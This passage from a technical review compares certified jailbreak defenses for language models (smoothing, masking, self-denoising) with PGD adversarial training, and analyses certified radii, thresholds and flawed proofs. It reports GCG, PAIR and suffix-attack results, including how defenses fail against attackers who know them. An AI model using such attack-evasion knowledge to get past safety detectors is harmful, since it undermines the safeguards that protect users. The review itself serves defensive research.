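| SmoothLLM noise (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 means that an attacker could replace any two tokens in a typical prompt without bringing the flagged share below τ. The larger numbers in the last row don't show stronger protection, because four characters may be less than one word.

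Larger radii require an extremely reliable detector. With masking at β = 0.1, the detector must flag just over 90% of the noisy copies to certify one replacement, just over 99% for two and just over 99.9% for three.

The suffix-attack experiment added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each prompt and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. With Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement.

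These radii are larger partly because the attacker cannot change the start of the request. Kumar and colleagues report that AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so the protected part is probably more than half of a typical request. The radius also counts replacements within a padded text of fixed length, so it does not prove that adding any six tokens has no effect.

The masking result is close to the maximum for this setup. Even if the detector flags all one million copies, the bound certifies at most 7 tokens at β = 0.25. More noise raises the limit, and the average radius grew to 12.35 tokens at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the radius is infinite, but only because the noise hides every token after the first ten, so the detector's answer no longer depends on them.

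Attack tests give a very different impression of randomized defenses. As described earlier, attackers who knew the whole defense left most deterministic defenses near 0% robustness and randomized ones at 62% to 88%. Robustness can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defense. When a safety reminder was added to Llama-3-8B's prompt, robustness was 90% or higher in six tests where the attacker did not know about the reminder and 0% in the test where the attacker did. These percentages measure how often a chatbot's reply contains a refusal phrase, while the radii describe a detector, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

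### How the threshold changes the radius

The radii above depend on a threshold of 0.000046, or 46 flagged copies in a million. With the more familiar threshold of one half, every radius would be zero.

Suppose β = 0.25 and the detector flags 95% of the noisy copies of the original prompt. The masking bound, p − (1 − β^d), gives these guarantees:

| Replaced tokens | Calculation | Guaranteed flagged share |
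|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.95 − 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 − 0.9375 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.95 − 0.984 | None |

The certified radius is therefore 2 at τ = 0.000046, 1 at τ = 0.1, and 0 at τ = 0.5. Even a perfect detector would have a radius of 0 at τ = 0.5, because the bound after one replacement cannot exceed 0.25.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the masking results for Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o with different thresholds. The average radius was 1.64 at their own threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1.

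With a very low threshold, the detector also needs a lot of compute. If an attacked prompt has a flagged share of 0.000046, a system that checks 100 noisy copies has less than a 0.5% chance of flagging any of them. A 99% chance requires about 100,000 copies, each of which needs a repair and a detector call. The certificate applies to an ideal detector that uses the exact share, so a detector that checks far fewer copies could easily miss prompts that the certificate covers.

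### False alarms

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by running the detector on harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt, and the detector flagged none of them. For any one prompt, this shows with 99% confidence that the true share of noisy copies the detector flags is at most 0.000046.

They say that this does not prove a false-alarm rate of zero. The confidence level applies to one prompt at a time, and they used the same prompts to set the threshold and to check it. A sensitive but harmless question could easily exceed the threshold. If the detector flagged one in 10,000 noisy copies of a question about medication overdoses, the flagged share would be 0.0001, more than twice the threshold.

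To reduce false alarms, the detector is instructed to classify unclear requests as safe. This may also make it miss vaguely worded harmful requests, and the certificate doesn't protect against those it misses.

### A few words can change the meaning

Even an ideal detector should have a small radius on short prompts, because replacing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. AdvBench includes a request for a video tutorial on how to commit fraud. If we replace "commit" with "avoid", the detector should stop flagging it. A certified radius of 1 for this prompt would prove that the smoothed detector flags the harmless version too.

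This can happen because of the low threshold. The noise hides "avoid" in some copies, and the repair model may well fill the gap with "commit". The detector only has to flag 46 such copies in a million for the system to reject the harmless prompt.

Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. A detector that always judges the meaning correctly can have a radius of at most K − 1. They estimated K for each of the 50 prompts, and K − 1 averaged 2.12, just above the certified radius for GPT-4o. These estimates have no independent check and may be too high. In the fraud example, changing one word is enough, so K is 1 and the correct radius is zero.

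The same critical words also limit the flagged share, because the noise hides all of them at once with probability β^K. If the detector cannot recognize the request without them, the flagged share is at most 1 − β^K, which is 93.75% for K = 2 and β = 0.25.

To test longer prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times, so the attacker has to change the critical words in every copy. The table shows the average limit on the radius, calculated from their estimates of K, and the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masking.

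| Copies of the request | Estimated limit (K − 1) | Radius, β = 0.1 | Radius, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 3.88 | 6.84 |

The certified radii stop growing well below the limit set by meaning. With this threshold and a million samples, masking can certify at most 4 tokens at β = 0.1 and 7 at β = 0.25, and both columns level off just below those values.

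A radius above the limit suggests that the detector is flagging some harmless prompts. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of the diffusion model to repair masked prompts, Llama-3-8B's average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the estimated limit of 2.12. They attribute this to GPT-4o's ability to reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the context even after the critical words have changed. The certificate is still valid despite these false positives.

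As with Gaussian noise, nobody can prove a better bound from the flagged share alone. Better certificates would need more information, such as how the detector behaves on several related prompts or how quickly its score can change. Chen and colleagues also suggest using a distance measure that reflects meaning better than a token count does.

### The radius condition in Certified Semantic Smoothing

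*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger radius. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, leaves the system prompt and chat template intact, keeps a random sample of k of the user's N tokens, and prevents the model from attending to the rest. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from these partial prompts, then take a majority vote. They recommend keeping 70% of the tokens and report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at that setting in their GCG tests.

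Suppose an attacker alters r tokens. As with RanMASK, the sample contains none of them with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In the worst case, the winning label A therefore loses a share 1 − ρ of the votes and the runner-up B gains it. For A to stay ahead, we need

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm instead require p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, a margin that is too small by 1.

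With two labels, the printed condition is equivalent to p_A − (1 − ρ) > 0. It therefore guarantees only that A keeps some votes, which would be enough for a detector with a threshold of zero but not for a majority vote.

At the recommended setting, the sample keeps 70% of the tokens, so it contains a given altered token 70% of the time, and ρ is 0.3 for a single change. The printed condition then requires a margin of only 0.4, while the correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because the margin can't exceed 1.

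The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius each condition could allow. The figures for the printed condition use the paper's confidence level of 99.9% and assume that all 100,000 samples agree.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Maximum under the printed condition | Maximum under the correct condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
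| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |

At the recommended setting, the method does not certify robustness to any changes. The reported radii for 50% and 70% are larger than the printed condition allows, so the wrong formula cannot be the only problem. The text also gives a certified accuracy of 94.1% for the recommended setting, but the table lists 94.1% as the accuracy on harmless questions and 89.4% as the certified accuracy under GCG.

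The attack results don't depend on the radius condition. Cheng and colleagues report that their method lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2%. The method may be a good empirical defense, but these results don't show how well it would work against a stronger attack.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The method randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, translating or paraphrasing. The chatbot answers each rewritten copy, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. The random changes are meant to break the attack, and the rewriting is meant to keep ordinary requests readable.

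Their theorem concerns the probability α that the chatbot refuses a single rewritten copy. If

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ),

then a vote over N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that α = 0.70 is already enough.

The theorem describes how voting works and gives no certified radius around a prompt. To use it as a guarantee, a defender would need to know that α is high enough for every possible attack, which is difficult to establish.

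Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α grows at least in proportion to the amount of noise, at a rate L that they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it cannot guarantee growth. An attack that noise barely affects would have a low α at every noise level.

Reworded requests may well be attacks of this kind, because the rewriting step is meant to preserve meaning. Pratap and colleagues tested Semantic Smoothing, the earlier method that inspired the seven operations, and found that attacks succeeded 16.00% of the time on average, compared with 13.33% without a defense. Voting can make a weak defense worse. If the chatbot refuses only 30% of the rewritten copies of a prompt, a vote over ten copies produces a refusal only 15% of the time.

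## Using PGD and noise to train a model before smoothing it

A vote over noisy copies helps only if the base model usually classifies them correctly. An ordinary model often doesn't, because developers train it on clean inputs and smoothing needs a lot of noise. With σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28 (0.5 × √3072), while the certified radii are mostly below 2. The noisy copies therefore look very different from the training images, and the model predicts several different labels for them.

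The certified radius depends directly on the vote, so a scattered vote makes it small. If the share of correct answers is p, the Gaussian certificate gives these radii at σ = 0.5:

| Share of correct answers p | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |

Cohen and colleagues used the simplest remedy, which is to add the same noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues' method, SmoothAdv, also uses PGD to look for images where the vote is weak, and trains the model on noisy copies of them.

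### SmoothAdv step by step

Let F(x) be the probability that the base model gives to the correct label of an image x. SmoothAdv works as follows:

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise, δ₁ to δₘ.
2. Add each sample to the current image x′ (at first, the original x). Run the base model on the m noisy copies and average the probabilities.
3. Compute the loss of that average, −log( (F(x′ + δ₁) + … + F(x′ + δₘ)) / m ). Move x′ in the direction that raises this loss. If x′ is now farther than ε from x, pull it back to that distance.
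4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x′ has moved K times, using the same noise samples throughout. Call the final point x̂.
5. Update the base model's weights by training on the m noisy copies of x̂, each with the correct label.
6. After training, certify each test image by smoothing: draw new noise, count the votes and calculate the radius.

The search uses probabilities because small changes to an image usually leave a vote count unchanged, so the count has no useful gradient.

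It also matters that SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues suggested a similar attack that averages the noisy copies' losses instead, but found that it didn't work well. An example with two labels and three noisy copies shows why. The table gives the probability of the correct label for each copy at two points the search might choose.

| Point | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
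|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.37 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attack on the average of the losses selects A, where one copy is badly wrong but the correct label still wins two votes to one, whereas SmoothAdv selects B, where all three copies vote for the wrong label.

### Where the proof comes from

The proof comes entirely from step 6, because the Gaussian certificate holds for any base model, regardless of its training. The number of PGD steps affects the radius only by changing the vote share p, since the formula for two labels, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), contains neither K nor ε. At σ = 0.5, the radius grows from 0.42 to 0.64 if longer training raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, but it stays at 0.42 if p doesn't change, even with 100 steps per update.

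Smoothing can certify a model at a larger radius than that of the attacks used to train it. One of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models was trained on attacks of length 0.25 at most, yet smoothing certified 7% of its test images at a radius of 2.25. The figure was 8% for a model trained on noise alone at the same noise level, so PGD training didn't help at that radius.

### The image results from 2019

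SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at every radius that Salman and colleagues tested. The table compares it with Cohen and colleagues' noise-only training on ImageNet.

| Radius | Noise only | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20% |

Each figure comes from whichever model did best at that radius, so no single model achieved them all. The test covered only 500 images, which leaves a margin of error of about 4 points on each figure. The paper's model-by-model results are slightly lower in places, with a best figure of 43% at a radius of 1.0. But the improvement is too consistent to be chance. Accuracy on unaltered images was only slightly lower. The model that reached 56% classified 65% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the noise-only model with the same amount of noise.

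SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were also higher than the noise-only models' accuracies under attack. This is unusually good evidence that SmoothAdv improves robustness, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

More training data can also strengthen the vote. When Salman and colleagues added ImageNet pictures and 500,000 unlabeled images to training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 rose from 73% to 81%.

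The smoothed models also did well against the attacker that IBP-based training targets, which can change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255. A ball with a radius of 0.435 contains all such changes, so a certificate for the ball covers them too. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images this way, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. In 2026, AD-CERT, which combines PGD, IBP and a teacher network, certified 65.08% with a clean accuracy of 79.21%. The comparison favors smoothing somewhat, because Salman and colleagues picked the best of all their models, including those trained on extra data. Their certificates can also be wrong up to 0.1% of the time.

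### Attacking the model without noise

Salman and colleagues tried two ways of using ordinary PGD training to make the base model robust before smoothing it, both with two attack steps. One version trained on the points that PGD found against the unsmoothed model. The other added noise to those points before training on them. Both gave lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

The distances probably explain much of the first result. These attacks moved an image by at most 2, so training on them does little to prepare the model for noise that moves an image by 28. In the second version, the model did train on noise, but PGD had searched for the worst change to a clean image, which may not be the worst change to a noisy one.

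SmoothAdv used a single noise sample in this comparison, so the average of the losses was the same as the loss of the average, and averaging cannot explain its advantage. SmoothAdv differed from the second version by adding the noise before the search instead of after it.

### How many steps, and what they cost

None of these experiments used 100 PGD steps in training. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one PGD step, or two steps of DDN, a related attack that looks for the closest input the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, they used 2 to 10 steps and up to 8 noise samples.

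In their CIFAR-10 results, the later PGD steps added little to certified accuracy. For each number of steps, the table shows the average certified accuracy of four models that differ in the attack radius ε. All of them used one noise sample.

| PGD steps in training | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 0.5, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise only, one model) | 43% | 23% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 28.5% |
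| 6 | 51.3% | 27.8% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to four helped, but a further increase to six did not. With DDN, the average in the first column stayed between 50% and 51% at two, four and six steps. More noise samples tended to help, so any extra computation should probably go to them first.

SmoothAdv needs the K + 1 passes of ordinary PGD training for each of its m noise samples, so the cost per image is

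m × (K + 1) passes,

counting a forward and backward pass as one.

| Training | Steps K | Noise samples m | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothAdv on ImageNet, PGD | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothAdv on ImageNet, DDN | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, largest setting | 10 | 8 | 88 |
| Hypothetical 100-step version | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Hypothetical 100-step version | 100 | 8 | 808 |

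The reported training times fit this count. On four graphics processors, training on ImageNet took from two days with noise alone to six days with SmoothAdv. At that rate, 100 steps with one noise sample would take about 200 days.

Attacks used only for testing can use far more noise samples than attacks used during training. With one sample, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD on the base model. Adding samples made it stronger up to about 128, but adding more made no noticeable difference.

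### Repairing the input before the vote

Training the base model on noise takes a lot of compute for very large models and is impossible for anyone who can't change the weights. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a second model in front of the base model to remove the noise. The certificate still holds because the two models together count as one base model in the proof.

PGD can improve this arrangement too. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied image classifiers behind a diffusion model, which estimates the noise and subtracts it. Whatever it misjudges stays in the picture:

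repaired image = original + σ × (true noise − estimated noise).

This method uses a PGD-like search to find the noise that, after denoising, leaves the traces that most confuse the classifier, then trains the classifier on the denoised images. SmoothAdv instead searches for a damaging change to the image itself. The method's reported certified accuracy is the highest so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

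A language model can repair the masked text itself. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) mask random words, have the model fill the gaps, and give the completed text back to the same model to classify. They repeat this for many masks and take a vote. The method needs no training, but each masked copy takes two calls to the model instead of one.

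They tested it on Alpaca, an early open chatbot. DeepWordBug, the attack in the table, misspells words, and here it could change up to 10% of them.

| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| RanMASK (masking only) | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Self-denoising | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

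Masking alone barely helped Alpaca, which had never been trained on masked text. Repairing the masked text raised accuracy under attack by about 12 points on both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than RanMASK with 5% of the words changed, with gains of 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These are probably relative gains rather than percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%. The certificates use RanMASK's algorithm, including its estimated factor, so some may be false.

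Wang and colleagues object that nobody checks whether the filled-in words fit the context. Bad guesses can narrow the majority in the vote and shrink the certified radius, but they cannot make a sound certificate false, because the model fills the gaps using only the masked text.

Filling in masked words works best when few are masked, but certifying a large radius requires masking many. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the method that fills in masked words only when at most 60% of the words are masked. Above that, the guesses tend to change the meaning, so the method deletes the masks instead. At 60% masking, two attacked words are both hidden in only about 36% of the copies, which is too few to guarantee a majority. Filling in words can therefore certify at most one replaced word,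 however good the guesses are, and any larger radius comes from texts with the masked words deleted.

Ji and colleagues also tested self-denoising against specific jailbreak attacks, which doesn't certify robustness to other attacks. They used prompts that had already worked on the chatbot Vicuna-13B. With 30% of words masked and repaired, the chatbot refused all of the GCG prompts and 86% of the PAIR prompts. When PAIR could attack the defended chatbot directly, the refusal rate was 68%, hardly better than the 66% for masking without repair.

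### Fine-tuning a language model on noisy traffic data

The clearest evidence that noise training can make a language model's poor certificate useful comes from network security. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to recognize attacks in records of network traffic. Each record is a list of numbers, such as packet counts and port numbers, which a template turns into a text prompt.

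Li adds Gaussian noise to the numeric traffic features before the template writes them out as text, and only to features that an attacker controls directly. The ordinary Gaussian certificate therefore applies, even though the classifier reads text. The certificate covers small shifts in those numbers but does not cover any rewording.

For each training record, Li included one clean copy and two noisy ones. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 with σ = 0.25. A model that gives every record the same label is perfectly robust, so a useful model must score higher than the "constant answer" column.

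| Dataset | Model | Constant answer | Clean fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 25% | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 25% | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 33% | 56.7% | 100% |

The radius of 0.05 is not very demanding, since a confirmed vote share of 58% is enough. An attacker who can shift each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by 0.05 can move the record by up to 0.187. The LLaMA3 model's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.187 was 69.4%. Li used only 200 noisy copies per record, so no certificate could exceed a radius of about 0.456. The median certificate for this model equaled that maximum, so at least half of the certified records had a unanimous vote.

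The training noise has to match the noise used for certification. Li tested a LLaMA3 model trained with noise on 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018. Its certified accuracy fell from 76% with noise on those 14 features to 4% with noise on all 25. A model trained with noise on all 25 features reached 57%.

The best number of noisy copies per record also varies by dataset. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 had an average vote share of 0.40 and a certified accuracy of 4% with two copies per record. Four copies raised certified accuracy to 76%. On CIC-IDS-2018, the same change lowered it from 76% to 61%. Each test used at most 168 records and apparently one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the rise from 4% to 76% is too large for that.

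The study also uses PGD, but to test the models rather than train them. Li generated the attacks against a different classifier, built from decision trees, and checked whether they also fooled the smoothed language models.

### Has anyone run PGD against a smoothed language model?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published work that runs multi-step PGD against a smoothed language model and trains on what it finds. Several projects have some of the parts:

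- **Noise training without PGD.** Li does this, and so do Cheng and colleagues, who fine-tune on partial prompts.
- **PGD training without smoothing.** Continuous adversarial training shifts embeddings, but attacks the model's answer to a single prompt, not a vote.
- **Smoothing of embeddings.** *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to a prompt's embeddings and combines the results as the chatbot generates each token. It reports fewer successful jailbreaks and describes the results as a proof of concept.
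- **Gradient attacks on a smoothed sequence classifier.** *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the deletion noise later used in CERT-ED, applies the deletions to the embeddings instead of the tokens. The averaged output then has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, which an attack can follow. The paper uses this to test a classifier, not to train one.

The *RS-Del* approximation suggests how a text version of SmoothAdv could work. A trainer would delete or mask the same positions in every attack step and average the model's probabilities over several such copies. The trainer would then shift the remaining embeddings to lower that average and train the model on the result. Smoothing would then certify the model as usual.

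It isn't clear that adding PGD would beat training on noise alone. In SmoothAdv, PGD and the certificate both measure changes as a distance between images. A text certificate counts replaced or edited tokens, while PGD would move embeddings by distances too short to reach another token. Any gain would also be limited, because even a unanimous vote certifies only 6 replaced tokens when 90% of tokens are masked.

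## The two guarantees compared on the same terms

The table compares PGD training, PGD combined with provable bounds, randomized smoothing, and PGD training followed by smoothing. K is the number of attack steps per update, and m is the number of noise samples in SmoothAdv. The table gives training compute as a multiple of that used in ordinary training, and a pass is one run of the model on one input.

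| | PGD training alone | PGD with provable bounds | Smoothing alone | PGD training, then smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | None | The answer stays correct | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Inputs covered | None | The whole perturbation set, usually small changes to every pixel | Everything within the certified radius, measured in pixel values, tokens or edits | All images within the certified radius |
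| Confidence | None | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Usually 95% to 99.9% per input | 99.9% per input |
| Model covered | None | The trained network | The smoothed model | The smoothed model |
| Training cost | K + 1 | K + 2 | About 1 | m × (K + 1) |
| Cost of an answer | 1 pass | 1 pass | Usually 100 to 1,000 passes | Usually 100 to 1,000 passes |
| Cost of a certificate | Not available | Up to 1,000 seconds per image | Usually 4,000 to 1,000,000 passes | About 100,000 passes |
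| Largest model shown | At least 8 billion parameters | About 10 million parameters | At least 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o (size not public) | About 25 million parameters |

Provable bounds give the strongest guarantee, but for the smallest models. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, note that most verifiers don't scale to networks such as ResNet-50, the 25-million-parameter image classifier in the last column. Smoothing also works on models whose parameters are secret, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas PGD training requires access to the weights.

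The 8-billion-parameter models in the smoothing column act as classifiers or safety detectors. Certificates for generated text are less developed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take images and text, but leaves open how to choose the noise for text prompts.

### A cost example

Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 updates with 100-step PGD. Each update takes 101 forward and backward passes over a batch, for a one-time total of 1.01 million. Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 forward passes for every query. By this count, smoothing requires more passes than adversarial training after 1,010 queries.

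But the two kinds of pass are very different in size. A training pass covers a whole batch, say 64 examples, and includes a backward pass. For an attack step, the backward pass costs about as much as the forward pass. For the final update it costs about twice as much, because it also computes gradients for the weights. One update therefore costs about 100 × 2 + 3 = 203 forward passes per example, and the full run costs

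10,000 × 64 × 203 ≈ 130 million forward passes.

That equals about 130,000 smoothed queries, which a service handling a million queries a day would reach in about three hours. With ten PGD steps, the usual number for language models, the figure would be about 15,000.

In this example, the search for attacks takes almost all of the training computation, and the weight updates take only 1.5%. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that weight updates made up less than 3% of the computation for R2D2, which searches over tokens, on each of three models with 1.3 to 7.5 billion parameters.

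The example still leaves out several things:

- **Waiting time.** A server can process many noisy copies at once, while PGD steps have to run one after another.
- **Input length.** Deleting 90% of the words makes each copy much shorter. Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK, which masks words instead.
- **Replies.** A classifier answers in one pass, but a chatbot needs a pass for every token it writes. Smoothing a chatbot's replies means paying for many whole replies.
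- **Certificates.** The 1,000 copies only produce an answer. CERT-ED uses another 4,000 to calculate a radius.

The developer also gets different things for the money, since only smoothing can produce a certificate.

### Text classifiers under the same attacks

Two older studies compared adversarial training and smoothing on text, with conflicting results about which is better. Both used word-swapping attacks on models far smaller than today's chatbots, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

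*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defenses on BERT. The attacker could choose from up to 50 replacements for each word and change up to 30% of the words in AG News texts or 10% in IMDB reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the defenses. SAFER and RanMASK are smoothing methods, and FreeLB++ is the researchers' own version of adversarial training.

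| Defense | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

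FreeLB++ did best in every test except BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK led. Like PGD, FreeLB++ moves embeddings by gradient steps, but it does not limit how far they can move. When Li and colleagues raised PGD's limit from 0.01 to 1 on AG News, the trained model's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2%.

With no limit on the size of the shifts, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD, then fell. This suggests that 100 steps may be too many, although in this setup extra steps also allowed larger shifts.

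The ranking depends on how the smoothed model combines its answers. The table uses the average of the base model's scores. With a majority vote instead, SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, far above FreeLB++. The vote hides the scores that guide the attack, as it does with RanMASK, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging for fair tests.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, by Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), also states that smoothing tends to perform worse than adversarial training on embeddings. It cites Li and colleagues for this, so the statement is not independent evidence.

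*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result with a method called RSMI, which adds Gaussian noise inside several layers of the model and masks the words that most affect the loss. The model first answers five times. If the vote is too close, RSMI runs the model on 50 more copies of the text with different masks.

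They tested it on AG News, IMDB and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the average accuracy under three word-swapping attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE). FreeLB is the original version, which limits the shifts.

| Dataset and model | No defense | FreeLB | SAFER | RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 90.6% / 11.3% | 92.9% / 23.3% | 91.8% / 31.0% | 92.2% / 65.1% |
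| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.1% / 8.1% | 93.2% / 29.3% | 93.2% / 38.8% | 93.0% / 77.5% |
| AG News, BERT | 93.9% / 43.9% | 95.0% / 52.2% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 92.7% / 75.1% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 93.9% / 51.1% | 95.1% / 51.7% | 93.6% / 66.6% | 94.3% / 81.5% |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 91.9% / 35.0% | 92.1% / 40.2% | 90.8% / 43.0% | 91.8% / 56.6% |

RSMI clearly won this comparison and lost almost no clean accuracy. Moon and colleagues averaged scores instead of voting, so RSMI's lead doesn't come from hiding scores from the attacker. But they left out FreeLB++, which won the earlier study, because other users had reported trouble reproducing it. FreeLB was unstable across three training runs on IMDB with RoBERTa. Its accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 0.2% to 17.3%, while RSMI's stayed between 69.5% and 73.4%.

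RSMI also combines smoothing with a step similar to adversarial training. During training, it moves the word embeddings one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. It is therefore closer to PGD training with one step instead of 100, followed by smoothing, than to smoothing alone, and we can't tell from the test how much each part contributed. Moon and colleagues applied RSMI to models as large as T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters.

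None of RSMI's scores are certified. Moon and colleagues prove a radius for shifts in the embeddings, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees an attacked text will stay inside it. The printed formula for the radius also seems wrong. With a single noise layer, it gives a radius proportional to 1/σ, while the standard Gaussian certificate is proportional to σ. At σ = 0.4, the printed radius is more than six times the standard one.

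RSMI needed less computation than FreeLB in training (1.9 times as much as ordinary training, compared with 2.8 times) but more for each answer (3.5 times as much as an ordinary model, compared with no increase). RSMI's computation per answer is low for smoothing because it uses few copies and calculates no certificate.

### Ahead on proofs, behind on attacks

A method can have the best certificates and still do worse against actual attacks. Nandy and colleagues describe this pattern in image classifiers, saying that smoothed models are much less resistant to attacks than adversarially trained ones. They rely on earlier papers for this claim and don't measure accuracy under attack themselves, but their experiments help explain how the pattern can occur.

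One reason is that noise lowers clean accuracy, which limits accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed model trained with noise at σ = 0.5 gave a correct, confident answer on 62% of unaltered images, while a PGD-trained network classified 82% correctly. Even if the smoothed model resisted every attack on the images it got right, its accuracy under attack would be 62%, lower than that of a PGD-trained network that kept 65%.

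The PGD-trained network does badly on certificates because its training didn't prepare it for heavy noise. Its accuracy fell from 82% on clean images to 22% with noise at σ = 0.5.

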